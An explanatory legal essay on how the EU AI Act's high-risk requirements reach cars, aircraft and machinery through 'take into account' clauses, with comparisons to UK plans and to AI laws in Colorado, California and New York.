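# Duties to take AI safety requirements into account, and how far they bind

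## What is a soft cross-reference, and how does one carry AI safety requirements into other laws?

A soft cross-reference is a clause in a law that obliges some body to consider requirements in another text, without ordering it to apply them. Typical wordings are "take into account", "have regard to" and "consider". A hard cross-reference makes those requirements binding, or forbids the body to fall below them. Suppose a flood agency publishes a guide on how high above the river new houses should stand. A planning law that obliges the town council to have regard to the guide when it grants permits contains a soft cross-reference. The reference would be hard if the law barred the council from permitting any house below the height given in the guide.

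Many AI laws rely on soft cross-references. The main example is the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act contains one set of safety requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which bind the manufacturers of some products directly. For cars, aircraft, trains, ships' equipment and, since July 2026, machinery, the requirements reach the manufacturer only through rules made under a different law. The standard-setter, the body that writes those detailed rules, is usually the European Commission, the EU's executive. How much of the AI Act the Commission has to carry over is unsettled.

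### The requirements, and a car that brakes for pedestrians

A car may have an AI component that detects pedestrians through the car's cameras and triggers the brakes. Article 6(1) of the Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 6 AI Act*, sets two conditions for classifying a product's AI as high-risk. The AI must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws listed in Annex I, or be such a product itself. The product must also need an independent third-party assessment before it goes on sale.

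The braking component easily meets the first condition. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. A component with another purpose also counts if its failure would endanger people. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of lane assistance, which a manufacturer may sell as a convenience but which could steer the car into a collision if it malfunctioned. On the second condition, a manufacturer needs official approval for a new type of car before selling it in the EU, and the Act's recitals (the numbered paragraphs of its preamble) include automotive products among those that undergo third-party assessment.

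High-risk status matters because of Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. Article 8 is a general duty to comply with the rest of that section, and Articles 9 to 15 set out the specific requirements.

| Article | Requirement | What it could mean for the braking component |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify, assess and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life | Find out when the detector misses people, for instance in rain or at night, and reduce those cases |
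| 10, data | Train, validate and test on data that meet quality criteria | Include children, wheelchair users and people in dark clothing |
| 11, documentation | Draw up technical documents that demonstrate compliance | Keep a file on the design, the training and the test results |
| 12, record-keeping | Build the system so that it can log events automatically over its lifetime | Log detections, braking and faults |
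| 13, transparency | Give users the information they need to interpret and use the system properly | State the speeds and light conditions in which the detector works |
| 14, human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Warn of faults and let a person take over |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Perform accurately enough, and withstand errors and attacks | Meet a set detection rate, and resist tampering with the cameras |

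### Section A and Section B

Whether these requirements bind a product's manufacturer depends on which section of Annex I lists the law covering that product. In the current list, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I*, Section A has eleven laws, on products such as toys, lifts, radio equipment, pressure equipment and medical devices. Section B has nine, on motor vehicles, farm vehicles, motorcycles, marine equipment, railways, aviation and machinery.

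For a Section A product the reference is hard. An example is a hospital heart monitor with an AI component that detects dangerous rhythms and sounds an alarm. If medical device law requires a third-party assessment of the monitor, the high-risk requirements "shall apply" to the AI component and form part of that assessment, under Article 43(3) as the European Union reworded it in 2026. A notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products before sale, can then check the monitor against both sets of rules together. A monitor that cannot keep logs does not comply with the AI requirements. The Commission may relax particular requirements for Section A products, but only where the product's own law gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection does not drop. The requirements start to apply to Section A products on 2 August 2028, but a proposed reform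 would soon remove medical devices from this regime.

The car is in Section B, so almost none of the Act applies to it. The braking component is still classed as high-risk, but Articles 9 to 15 place no duty on the company that builds it. The articles that do apply insert soft cross-references into the sectoral laws. *Article 109*, a page in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, contains the clause for automated vehicles. It says that when the Commission adopts technical rules on AI safety components, the high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account". This duty falls on the Commission, and the manufacturer has to comply with the rules the Commission then writes.

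The car in the example must be an automated vehicle, meaning one that can drive itself for certain periods without continuous supervision by the driver, because the clause doesn't cover the rules for ordinary cars' emergency braking. The main vehicle safety law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), requires ordinary passenger cars to have emergency braking that detects pedestrians and cyclists, but the power to write technical rules for that braking has no such clause. For an ordinary car, the more likely link to the AI safety requirements is the general vehicle approval law, to which the European Commission's *Article 107* adds a similar clause on delegated acts.

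### Why legislators choose the soft form

*Recital 49* of the AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains why the Act treats these sectors differently. The Commission is to take the requirements into account on the basis of each sector's "technical and regulatory specificities", without interfering with the sector's existing approval and enforcement systems.

Human oversight illustrates the technical difficulty. In a hospital, it can mean that a doctor looks at the AI's output and decides what to do. When a pedestrian steps in front of a car, there may be only a second to brake, so nobody can review the AI's decision first. For emergency braking in ordinary cars, EU vehicle law deals with this by requiring that the driver can override the system, but a fully automated car may have no driver. A single requirement written for all high-risk AI will fit some of these cases badly,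 and automotive engineers may find a better way to achieve the same end.

The existing approval system is a different kind of obstacle. National authorities approve each vehicle type against a long list of technical regulations, many of which come from the United Nations. For example, the requirement on emergency braking for pedestrians and cyclists refers to UN Regulation No 152, and the European Union treats approval under the listed UN regulations as EU approval. EU legislators cannot rewrite a UN regulation alone. If they made the AI Act bind carmakers directly, a car could pass the UN test and still be illegal to sell in the EU.

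The way vehicle law is drafted also suits soft references. According to a recital to one EU vehicle approval regulation, reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, the legislators set only "the fundamental rules and principles" and leave further technical detail to the Commission. They can therefore add a clause on what the Commission must consider when it fills in that detail.

Bargaining also affects which section a law is in. Machinery was in Section A until the 2026 amendments moved it to Section B. The European Union justified the move by pointing to overlaps between the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act and to the need for simpler rules. *AI Omnibus Implementation Rollbacks*, from the British research institute BISI, describes the new treatment of AI in regulated products as a core component of the political deal and counts it among the concessions to industry. Manufacturers benefit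 because, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, they will in principle not have to carry out a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act. Machinery received a firmer clause than cars have, which looks like part of what was conceded in return for the move.

Soft wording helps in such negotiations because people who disagree can all vote for it. Those who want one AI standard for every sector can point to the reference, and those who want their sector left alone can point to the word "account". The Commission, and perhaps later a court, must then deal with the disagreement.

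### How the Commission makes the detailed rules

The Commission has two instruments for this work, both legally binding. It can use a delegated act to supplement legislation or amend its non-essential parts. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, can each block such an act. Under the vehicle safety regulation, they have two months to object, and either can extend that period by two more. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt these acts.

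The Commission uses implementing acts to set uniform technical detail, and a committee of national representatives checks the drafts. For cars, this is the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles. If the committee delivers no opinion on a draft, the Commission may not adopt it. The technical rules for automated cars are implementing acts, so the Parliament cannot veto them. If it thought the rules on the braking component were too weak, it would have to oppose them in some other way.

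One such lever is judicial review, in which a court checks whether a public body acted lawfully. If someone complained about the braking component, a court would ask whether the Commission did what the law required before it left out lifetime logs, without judging whether those logs are good engineering.

### Rules without logs

Suppose the Commission adopts rules for automated cars that reflect everything in the table except Article 12. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be technically capable of automatically recording events over its lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the organisation using the system monitor its operation.

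The Commission could have reasons to leave this out. EU vehicle law already requires event data recorders, which store the car's speed, its braking and the state of its safety systems shortly before, during and immediately after a collision. To protect privacy, the data must be anonymous, and national authorities may obtain them only for accident research and analysis. The Commission might keep requiring a recorder of this kind in automated cars and decide that it is enough. It might add that a record of what a car's cameras detect over the car's lifetime would reveal a good deal about the people inside and outside it.

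Such a recorder is designed mainly to record collisions. If the AI component fails to see a pedestrian who jumps clear, or brakes hard for a shadow on an empty road, the recorder need not store anything. An engineer looking for a fault before it kills someone would want records of those events. The Commission's rules would therefore be weaker than the requirements it had to take into account. Whether this weakening, or dilution, is lawful depends on what "taken into account" means. The AI Act does not define the phrase, which can be read in at least three ways.

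On the loosest reading, the Commission must consider Article 12 and may then choose freely. This would be a duty of process, which governs how a body reaches its decision but not the outcome. The Commission's file would have to show that officials had really considered lifetime logging, but they could then reject it because of the cost. The contrast with Section A favours this reading, since legislators wrote "shall apply" for heart monitors but chose other words for cars.

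On a stricter reading, the Commission would have to follow Article 12 unless it had good reasons to depart from it and stated them clearly. This is known as the cogent reasons test. The argument from crash recorders and privacy might pass, depending on how well the Commission supported it. Giving no reasons would fail, and a general wish to spare industry expense probably would too. Recital 49 lends this reading some support because it ties the exercise to the specificities of each sector, and a reason that isn't particular to cars is hard to justify on that basis. However, neither the recital nor the clause for automated vehicles expressly requires the Commission to justify a departure.

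On the strictest reading, the Commission would have to reproduce the requirements in substance. It could change their form, for example by extending the crash recorder to also store missed pedestrians and false alarms throughout the car's life. But the finished rules would have to secure what Article 12 secures, so this would be a duty of result, meaning a duty to reach a stated outcome. Rules that left the near misses unrecorded would breach it, even if the Commission explained its choice carefully and honestly. Recital 49 also gives this reading some support by describing the requirements as "mandatory", though the word may refer only to their force where they apply directly.

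## What do the EU clauses say, and how strong is their wording?

The clauses that use the phrase "taken into account", and the recitals around them, are evidence of what legislators meant by it. Articles 102 to 109 added the phrase to eight sectoral laws in 2024. In 2026 the Parliament and the Council added it to more parts of aviation law, and in the same regulation wrote a much firmer clause for machinery.

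### The eight amendments

Each of the eight articles adds a sentence or paragraph to another law, at a point where that law empowers the Commission to write detailed rules. The table follows the text in *CHAPTER XIII*, an online copy of the Act's final provisions from the law firm Hannes Snellman.

| Article of the AI Act | Law it amends | When the Commission must take the requirements into account |
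|---|---|---|
| 102 | Regulation 300/2008, aviation security | When it adopts detailed measures on the specification, approval and use of security equipment |
| 103 | Regulation 167/2013, farm and forestry vehicles | When it adopts delegated acts under Article 17(5) |
| 104 | Regulation 168/2013, motorcycles, three-wheelers and quadricycles | When it adopts delegated acts under Article 22(5) |
| 105 | Directive 2014/90/EU, marine equipment | When it adopts technical specifications and testing standards, and in its activities under Article 8(1) |
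| 106 | Directive 2016/797, railways | When it adopts delegated acts under Article 5(1) or implementing acts under Article 5(11) |
| 107 | Regulation 2018/858, approval of motor vehicles | When it adopts delegated acts under Article 5(3) |
| 108 | Regulation 2018/1139, aviation safety | When it adopts delegated or implementing acts under six different articles |
| 109 | Regulation 2019/2144, vehicle safety | When it adopts implementing acts on automated vehicles under Article 11(2) |

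Articles 103 to 109 all provide that if the acts in the right-hand column concern AI systems that are safety components, the high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account". The word "shall" obliges the Commission to do this, but the wording leaves open what taking them into account involves.

Article 102 is wider because it covers any AI system in aviation security equipment, whether or not the AI is a safety component. For example, when the Commission writes approval rules for airport scanners that use AI to pick out suspicious bags, it has to consider the AI requirements.

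Article 105 is wider in a different way, because the Commission must also take the AI requirements into account when it works on international standards. Article 8(1) of the marine equipment directive concerns the development of such standards for ships' equipment, for example at the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping. In the other sectors, the duty arises only when the Commission adopts its own rules.

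The clauses do not quite match recital 49's explanation of them. The recital mentions AI systems that are safety components and also those "which are themselves products", whereas Articles 103 to 109 mention only safety components. The recital also refers to "any relevant delegated or implementing acts" under the eight laws, but each article covers only some of the powers to adopt such acts. For this reason, the rules on emergency braking in ordinary cars have no such clause.

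### The qualifications in recital 49

None of the eight articles repeats the recital's two qualifications, on sectoral specificities and on non-interference with existing systems. Only the first bears on the content of the rules, because the second protects institutions. Aviation already has authorities that certify aircraft, for example, so the Commission should not use an aviation act to hand AI software to separate AI inspectors. But non-interference is no reason to drop a substantive requirement. The national authority that approves a car's brakes could also check whether the car records near misses, without any change to the approval system.

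The operative text contains a similar idea. This matters because recitals explain a law and cannot create duties by themselves, so these qualifications might carry little weight alone. Under Article 112(12), also reproduced by Hannes Snellman, amendments to the AI Act and "relevant delegated or implementing acts" that concern Section B laws must take into account each sector's regulatory specificities and its existing mechanisms and authorities.

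It is unclear whether the "relevant" acts include those the Commission adopts under the sectoral laws. If they do, then when the Commission writes rules for automated cars, it must take into account both the AI requirements and how vehicle regulation already works. The same verb governs both duties, and the Commission could not give full effect to both where they conflict, which suggests that the verb allows some weighing of one against the other.

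### What changed in July 2026

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) made Articles 102 to 110 apply from 27 July 2026, the day it entered into force, instead of 2 August 2026. Article 110 concerns collective lawsuits on behalf of consumers and contains no duty to take AI safety requirements into account.

Until August 2028, the Commission therefore has to take account of requirements that do not yet bind any product manufacturer. The wording allows this because it refers to requirements "set out" in the Act, whether or not they apply yet. It also relies on the definition of a safety component, which already applies, and not on high-risk classification under Article 6(1), which starts only in August 2028. If the Commission adopts rules for automated cars in 2027, it must still take account of Article 12, even though nobody has to keep logs yet.

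Article 108 originally attached the formula to six articles of the aviation safety regulation, which cover the airworthiness of aircraft, air traffic management and drones. The 2026 regulation attaches it to seven more (Articles 27, 31, 32, 36, 39, 50 and 53), which cover flight crews, air operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. For example, rules on aerodrome equipment, such as a camera system that uses AI to spot debris on a runway, come under Article 36, which had no AI clause until July 2026.

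In six of the thirteen aviation articles, the duty applies "without prejudice to paragraph 2" of the same article, so the AI requirements cannot displace what paragraph 2 already requires of the Commission. Legislators did not add a comparable qualification to the vehicle safety regulation.

The machinery clause has a different origin. In a Council note of 13 May, the title of the negotiated draft still named only the AI Act and the aviation regulation as the laws to amend (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). The final title adds the Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230. In recital 42, which explains the move to Section B, legislators wrote that protection against AI risks in machinery should stay consistent with the AI Act.

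### The machinery clause beside the ordinary formula

The new clause, in Article 8 of the Machinery Regulation, obliges the Commission to adopt delegated acts that add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III, the list of health and safety requirements that machines must meet. The table shows this clause beside the wording used for cars, aircraft, trains and ships.

| | Ordinary formula | Machinery clause |
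|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Commission adopts rules under one of the listed powers | No trigger: the Commission has to adopt delegated acts |
| Deadline | None | The acts must apply by 2 August 2028 |
| Verb | The requirements "shall be taken into account" | The new rules must ensure that the relevant requirements "are reflected" |
| Level of protection | Not mentioned | Must be consistent with the AI Act |
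| Provisions covered | Articles 8 to 15 | The relevant requirements of Articles 8 to 15, and of Articles 17 (quality management), 19 (keeping logs), 72 (monitoring after sale) and 73 (reporting serious incidents) |
| AI systems covered | Safety components; in aviation security, any AI system | High-risk safety components, and high-risk AI systems that are themselves machinery |

Suppose a factory robot has an AI component that stops the arm when a worker's hand comes too close. Under the machinery clause, the Commission could hardly leave out event logs just because it preferred to, since the list of provisions to reflect includes Article 12, on the capacity to record events, and Article 19, on keeping the records. The list also includes Article 73, so the maker would probably have to report serious accidents. The ordinary formula doesn't mention Article 19 or Article 73. For an automated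 car, the Commission could therefore satisfy even the strictest reading of "taken into account" without any rule on how long the manufacturer keeps its logs, provided that no requirement in Articles 8 to 15 covers the point.

A transitional rule on technical standards also suggests that the machinery requirements should stay close to those of the AI Act. European standards organisations write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a product that follows them is legally presumed to comply. Until such standards exist for AI under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may rely on those written for the AI Act. This would make little sense if the two laws required different things.

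The machinery clause still leaves the Commission some discretion. It covers only "relevant" requirements, so the Commission can decide that a requirement isn't relevant to machinery, and reflecting a requirement doesn't necessarily mean copying it. The standard of protection is also looser than in Section A, where the Commission may relax a requirement only if protection is at least equal. For machinery, the level of protection only has to be consistent with the AI Act, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a slightly weaker rule meets that test.

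The deadline is also weak because legislators included no fallback in case the Commission is late. Machinery left Section A on 27 July 2026, so the high-risk requirements can no longer bind its manufacturers directly. Legislators wrote in recital 42 that the deadline was meant to avoid a legal gap, but if the Commission missed it, the AI Act's requirements would not apply to the factory robot at all until the new acts applied.

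### The French wording

All official language versions of an EU law are equally authentic, so a nuance in the English text matters less if another version lacks it. The French edition of the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) gives the usual wording as *il est tenu compte des exigences*, literally "account is taken of the requirements". French legislation commonly states obligations in the present tense, and the French and English phrases are equally strong.

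The French text uses more than one expression for "take into account". Under the provision on codes of conduct, the AI Office and the member states "shall take into account" the interests of small firms, which in French is *prennent en considération*. The provision on penalties uses the same English verb, but the French is *tiennent compte*. Legislators seem to have treated the two French expressions as synonyms, which is a reason not to rely much on small differences between verbs.

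For machinery, the English text uses "ensure" twice, once for reflecting the requirements and once for the level of protection. The French uses *veillent à refléter* ("see to it that they reflect") for the first and *assure* ("secures") for the second. This difference is weak support for arguing that only the level of protection is a firm duty of result, because the same French text elsewhere uses *veiller à* where the English has "ensure".

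The Parliament and the Council have two months to object to the Commission's machinery acts in the English version, but three in the French. Either institution can extend the period by the same length again. One version presumably contains a mistake, which could leave the deadline in doubt when one of them wants to object.

### Arguments for a weak duty

The contrast with the machinery clause is the most obvious argument that the ordinary formula demands little. Legislators used both wordings in the same regulation, with the aviation clauses in Article 2 and the machinery clause in Article 3. They therefore knew how to make the Commission secure an outcome and chose not to do so for aircraft.

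The stronger machinery clause may reflect the history of the two sectors, and need not mean that legislators thought little of the older formula. Manufacturers of machinery were about to leave a regime in which the requirements would have bound them directly, so legislators needed firm wording to keep the protection from falling. Aircraft had always been in Section B, so nothing was being taken away. Even so, the aircraft clause lacks the firmer wording, and any guarantee of the same outcome has to come from somewhere else.

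The machinery clause also imposes both kinds of duty in one sentence, which requires the Commission to "take into account the objectives" of the AI Act and to ensure a consistent level of protection. If taking something into account already meant securing it, the second duty would add little. This suggests that legislators saw considering and ensuring as separate tasks, although the comparison is imperfect because objectives are vaguer than requirements.

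Wording elsewhere in the Act also suggests that a duty to take requirements into account is weaker than a duty to comply with them. Article 111(1) covers the EU's large-scale IT systems, such as its visa and border databases. AI components placed in those systems before August 2027 "shall be brought into compliance" with the Act by the end of 2030. The next sentence says the Act's requirements "shall be taken into account" when the EU evaluates the systems or replaces the laws behind them. The Act also has an intermediate expression. In several places the Commission must take "utmost account" of the opinion of the European Artificial Intelligence Board, a body of national representatives, but the word "utmost" does not appear in Articles 102 to 109.

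When the duty applies may matter more in practice than how strongly it is worded. In most sectors it applies only "when adopting" certain acts, and the clauses themselves set no date by which the Commission must adopt them. If the Commission writes no new rules on AI in trains, the duty does not apply, and existing rules can stay as they are until the Commission decides to amend them. This would be true even if "taken into account" meant "reproduced in full". For the braking component, an indefinite delay could leave Article 12 without effect as surely as a weak rule would, and the Commission would not have to defend a decision.

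### Arguments for a stronger duty

The best textual evidence for a stronger duty is Article 60a, a testing provision that the 2026 regulation added to the AI Act. It lets member states allow companies to test Section B AI systems in real-world conditions, for example on public roads. The stated purpose is to verify whether the systems conform to Articles 8 to 15, which is odd on its face because those articles do not bind the makers of such systems.

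Legislators gave the explanation in recital 27, which says that the sectoral acts "will, in due course, incorporate requirements corresponding to" those of Articles 8 to 15. The French wording is at least as firm. It says the acts *intégreront, en temps utile*, which can be read as "will incorporate, in good time". On this account, testing prepares companies for rules that are coming. If the Commission were free to leave lifetime logging out of the rules for automated cars, a company could spend months testing its car against a requirement that would never bind it.

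Recital 27 has limits as evidence. It is a forecast in a passage about testing, and legislators wrote it two years after Articles 102 to 109. It refers to "corresponding" requirements, which need not be identical, and "in due course" sets no deadline. Article 60a also has some use without the forecast, because a carmaker might voluntarily meet the Act's standard and want to show this to customers or insurers. Still, the recital records what the Parliament and the Council expected the clauses normally to lead to. That expectation is hard to reconcile with the Commission considering the requirements and then leaving most of them out because they are inconvenient.

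Recital 44, on aviation, is more naturally read as extending the duty to take the high-risk requirements into account to all the relevant powers than as making that duty more demanding. Legislators wrote there that they were amending additional articles to ensure that the requirements "are fully covered" when the Commission adopts aviation acts. Read alone, this could mean that aviation rules must contain every requirement in full. But legislators also called the amendment a "technical correction" and repeated the qualifications from recital 49 about specificities and non-interference. The correction was needed because seven aviation articles had no clause containing the duty.

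Article 2(2) of the AI Act has the advantage of being operative text. It allows the Act's rules on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised environments for developing and testing new AI, to apply to Section B products "only in so far as" the high-risk requirements "have been integrated" in the sectoral law. A supporter of a strong duty can argue that the word "integrated" shows legislators expected the requirements to become part of that law, which is more than having officials read and weigh them. An opponent can reply that "only in so far as" would be unnecessary if integration were bound to be complete, so legislators must have foreseen that some requirements might be integrated late, in part or never. The condition seems the better guide, because it has a legal effect of its own, while the verb only names what has to happen before the sandbox rules apply.

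These texts make it hard to argue either that the Commission must reproduce the high-risk requirements for cars or aircraft, or that incorporating them is merely optional. They are less clear on whether the Commission must give good reasons for departing from them. Legislators did write a duty to give reasons into the 2026 regulation, where it applies to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the Act. If a national authority asks the office to look into a company, the office must take utmost account of the request. It then has four months to announce that it will act or to give "its reasons for not exercising its powers". Articles 102 to 109 contain no similar duty, so any obligation to justify leaving lifetime logs out of the rules for automated cars, for example, must come from the general EU law on how institutions explain their acts.

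## Which AI laws outside the EU refer to standards in this way?

The UK government and three US states have also referred to AI standards without making them binding. The UK government planned to place a duty on its regulators, much as the EU places one on the Commission, while Colorado, California and New York passed laws that place duties on companies. Only California's law is in force in late 2026. The UK never legislated, Colorado repealed its clause before it took effect, and New York's law starts on 1 January 2027.

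### The UK's planned duty on regulators

In a March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK government proposed that existing regulators, such as those for finance and medicines, apply five principles to AI in their own fields: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. A statutory duty would require the regulators "to have due regard to the cross-sectoral principles".

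If the financial regulator had written guidance on AI systems that decide who gets a bank loan, the duty would have required it to consider whether rejected applicants could contest the decision. The duty would not have bound the banks, so an applicant could not have relied on it in a claim against one. The applicant could have used it only in a judicial review of the regulator, where English courts already have case law on "due regard" from other fields.

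The principles are also much less specific than the AI Act's requirements. Article 12 requires logging over a system's lifetime, so anyone can check a finished rule against it and see what is missing. A regulator told to consider "appropriate" transparency has to decide what is appropriate, so even a duty to comply with the five principles would have left regulators a good deal of freedom.

In February 2024 the UK government postponed the duty. According to the legal blog Data Protection Report, it expected to introduce the duty after reviewing an initial period in which regulators applied the principles without it. The government later planned a different kind of law. *UK AI regulation*, a guide by the law firm RPC, describes a bill that would cover only the most advanced AI models and make companies' existing voluntary commitments legally binding. The government was due to publish the bill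 in late 2024 but has not released a draft.

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, included a comparable clause in a private member's bill, which an individual member introduces without government backing. Clause 2 of the 2023 text, the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, provides that a new AI Authority, whose tasks would include accrediting independent AI auditors, "must have regard to" the same five principles. However, clause 1 would let a minister dissolve the authority after a consultation, and the duty would then no longer apply to anyone.

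Holmes reintroduced the bill on 4 March 2025. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025), which tracks its progress, lists no activity after the first reading, when a bill is formally introduced in Parliament. In February 2026 Holmes (2026) was still calling for a "cross-cutting" AI bill.

### Consideration, disclosure and defence

American states have used standards in three ways in their AI laws for companies. Suppose an employer uses an AI system to rank job applicants, and a published standard recommends testing such systems for bias. The table shows what each kind of clause would mean for an employer that skips the test.

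| Kind of clause | What the law demands | If the employer skips the bias test |
|---|---|---|
| Consideration | The employer's practices must be reasonable in light of the standard | The attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can argue that they were unreasonable, and the employer can reply that it had a good substitute |
| Disclosure | The employer must publish how it uses the standard | There is no breach if it is open about this, but there may be one if it claimed to run the test |
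| Defence | Nothing, but following the standard protects the employer if someone accuses it of breaking the law | There is no breach, but the employer may lose the protection |

A disclosure clause can still influence what companies do, because few employers would want to publish that they don't test for bias. But an enforcer can act only on what an employer said or failed to say, unless the law also requires the employer to do what it said it would. If a law makes following a standard a defence, companies have a reason to follow it, but an enforcer can't act against them just for not following it.

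### Colorado's 2024 Act

Colorado's AI Act combined a requirement to consider standards with a legal defence. It aimed to prevent discrimination by AI in important decisions about people, such as those on jobs. A company using high-risk AI for such decisions needed a programme to manage the risk of discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly (2024) provided that this programme "must be reasonable considering" a recognised standard, the company's size and complexity, the nature and scope of its AI systems, and the sensitivity and volume of its data.

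The Act named two standards that companies could use. One was the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency. The other was ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations manage AI. Companies could also use another recognised framework if it was at least as strict as the Act, or any framework that the attorney general designated.

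The word "considering" set out what the attorney general and the courts were to look at when they judged the employer's programme, and did not oblige the employer to consider anything. An employer could comply without ever opening the NIST framework if its programme was good enough, and studying the framework would not make up for a weak programme. On the loosest reading of the EU formula, by contrast, proper study would be enough for the Commission to comply.

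A Colorado court would also have gone further than a court does in judicial review, because the judge would have had to decide whether the employer's programme was in fact reasonable. The judge could have used the NIST framework as evidence of what a careful organisation does. A soft reference can therefore constrain a company more than similar words constrain a regulator. The constraint was still loose, because the standard was only one of several factors and an employer could argue that a recommended test made little sense for a business of its size.

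Only the attorney general could enforce the Act. He could demand to see an employer's programme and sue the employer for an unfair trade practice. He could also make rules on what programmes had to contain, so he could have turned parts of the NIST framework into fixed requirements. But he could also have weakened the reference, because the condition that a framework be at least as strict as the Act did not apply to frameworks he designated himself.

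The defence had two conditions. First, the employer must have found and corrected the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review. Second, the employer had to be "otherwise in compliance with" both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with an accepted alternative. The employer had to prove that it met both conditions. Proving compliance with the NIST framework would have been difficult because it is guidance that organisations adapt to their own needs, and it sets no threshold for compliance.

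The defence applied only in cases brought by the attorney general. Rejected applicants could not sue under the Act, but they could still sue under other laws, such as those against discrimination, and the employer could not use the Act's defence in those cases.

### The repeal

None of these provisions of the 2024 Act took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The Act was due to apply from 1 February 2026, but in 2025 the legislature moved the date to 30 June 2026, and Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement on 14 May 2026. No court decided what "reasonable considering" required.

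Opponents objected mainly to the Act's breadth and cost. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) describes heavy pressure from industry and a federal lawsuit by x.AI, the developer of the Grok chatbot. Polis himself had warned of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed the Act in 2024.

The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies from 1 January 2027. It requires no risk programme and mentions neither NIST nor ISO. An employer that uses AI to help choose between applicants will have to tell them, explain the AI's role to those it rejects, and offer those it rejects a human review where commercially reasonable. The employer could meet these duties without testing the system for bias, although discrimination law still applies.

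The attorney general alone enforces the new law as well, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. If he thinks a violation can be cured, he must normally give the company 60 days to cure it before suing, but he need not do this for companies that break the law knowingly or repeatedly. Correcting the violation is enough under the new law, at least until the cure period expires in 2030, whereas the 2024 Act's defence also required the company to comply with a recognised standard.

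Colorado's legislature kept one instruction to take something into account, but it concerns industry practice. The legislature intends the attorney general to write rules on explanations in a way that "accounts for sector-specific practices while ensuring" that consumers receive meaningful information. Like the EU's machinery clause, this sentence combines a duty to consider with a duty to secure a result. The attorney general's office filed draft rules on 11 August 2026 and accepted comments until at least 26 October, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. The law requires final rules by 1 January 2027.

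The x.AI lawsuit could delay enforcement. The court ordered the attorney general not to act on violations that occur up to 14 days after it rules on x.AI's planned request for a preliminary injunction. The order also covers the replacement law.

### Disclosure in California

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied a disclosure clause to the largest AI developers since 1 January 2026. The law covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and imposes its strictest duties only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

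The framework required by California's SB 53 must describe how the developer "approaches" a list of subjects, starting with "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law names no standard and does not oblige developers to adopt one. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes the bill as requiring developers only to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the developer's "alignment" with standards among the things a framework must document, but a developer whose practices align little with standards could still comply by describing its approach honestly.

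The law also obliges large developers to "comply with" their own frameworks, so what a developer chooses to write in its framework can become binding. If a developer writes that it will follow a particular NIST testing procedure before every release, and then releases a model without doing so, the attorney general can seek a civil penalty, even though no law required the procedure. If the developer also announced that it had followed its framework, that may be a second violation, because the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

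Developers benefit from making vague promises under this arrangement. A developer that writes "we review relevant standards and adopt those we consider suitable" gives the attorney general very little to enforce. A developer can also withdraw a promise by changing its framework, though if the change is material it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The justification doesn't have to be a good one, so this requirement is much weaker than a cogent reasons test.

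Earlier versions of the bill were more demanding. The digests collected in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that one version would have required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail". Another would have required an independent audit every year, starting in 2030, of whether developers had substantially complied with their own safety protocols. The legislature dropped the audit, so the attorney general has to find out about broken promises in other ways, such as from employees, whom the law protects if they report violations.

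In its findings, the legislature stated its intent to "create more transparency" but did not present disclosure as a guarantee of safety, adding that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a national law should go further. The advocacy group wants federal agencies to be able to start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the results, which would replace SB 53's soft reference to standards with a binding one.

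### New York's RAISE Act

The group's preferred template was New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act as the state legislature first passed it. That version required companies to have reasonable safeguards and to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The attorney general could have challenged a dangerous release even if the developer had kept every promise it had published.

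Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that align New York's law with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk summarizes the law as requiring large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks. As in California, a developer that commits to a standard in its framework will therefore have to keep to it.

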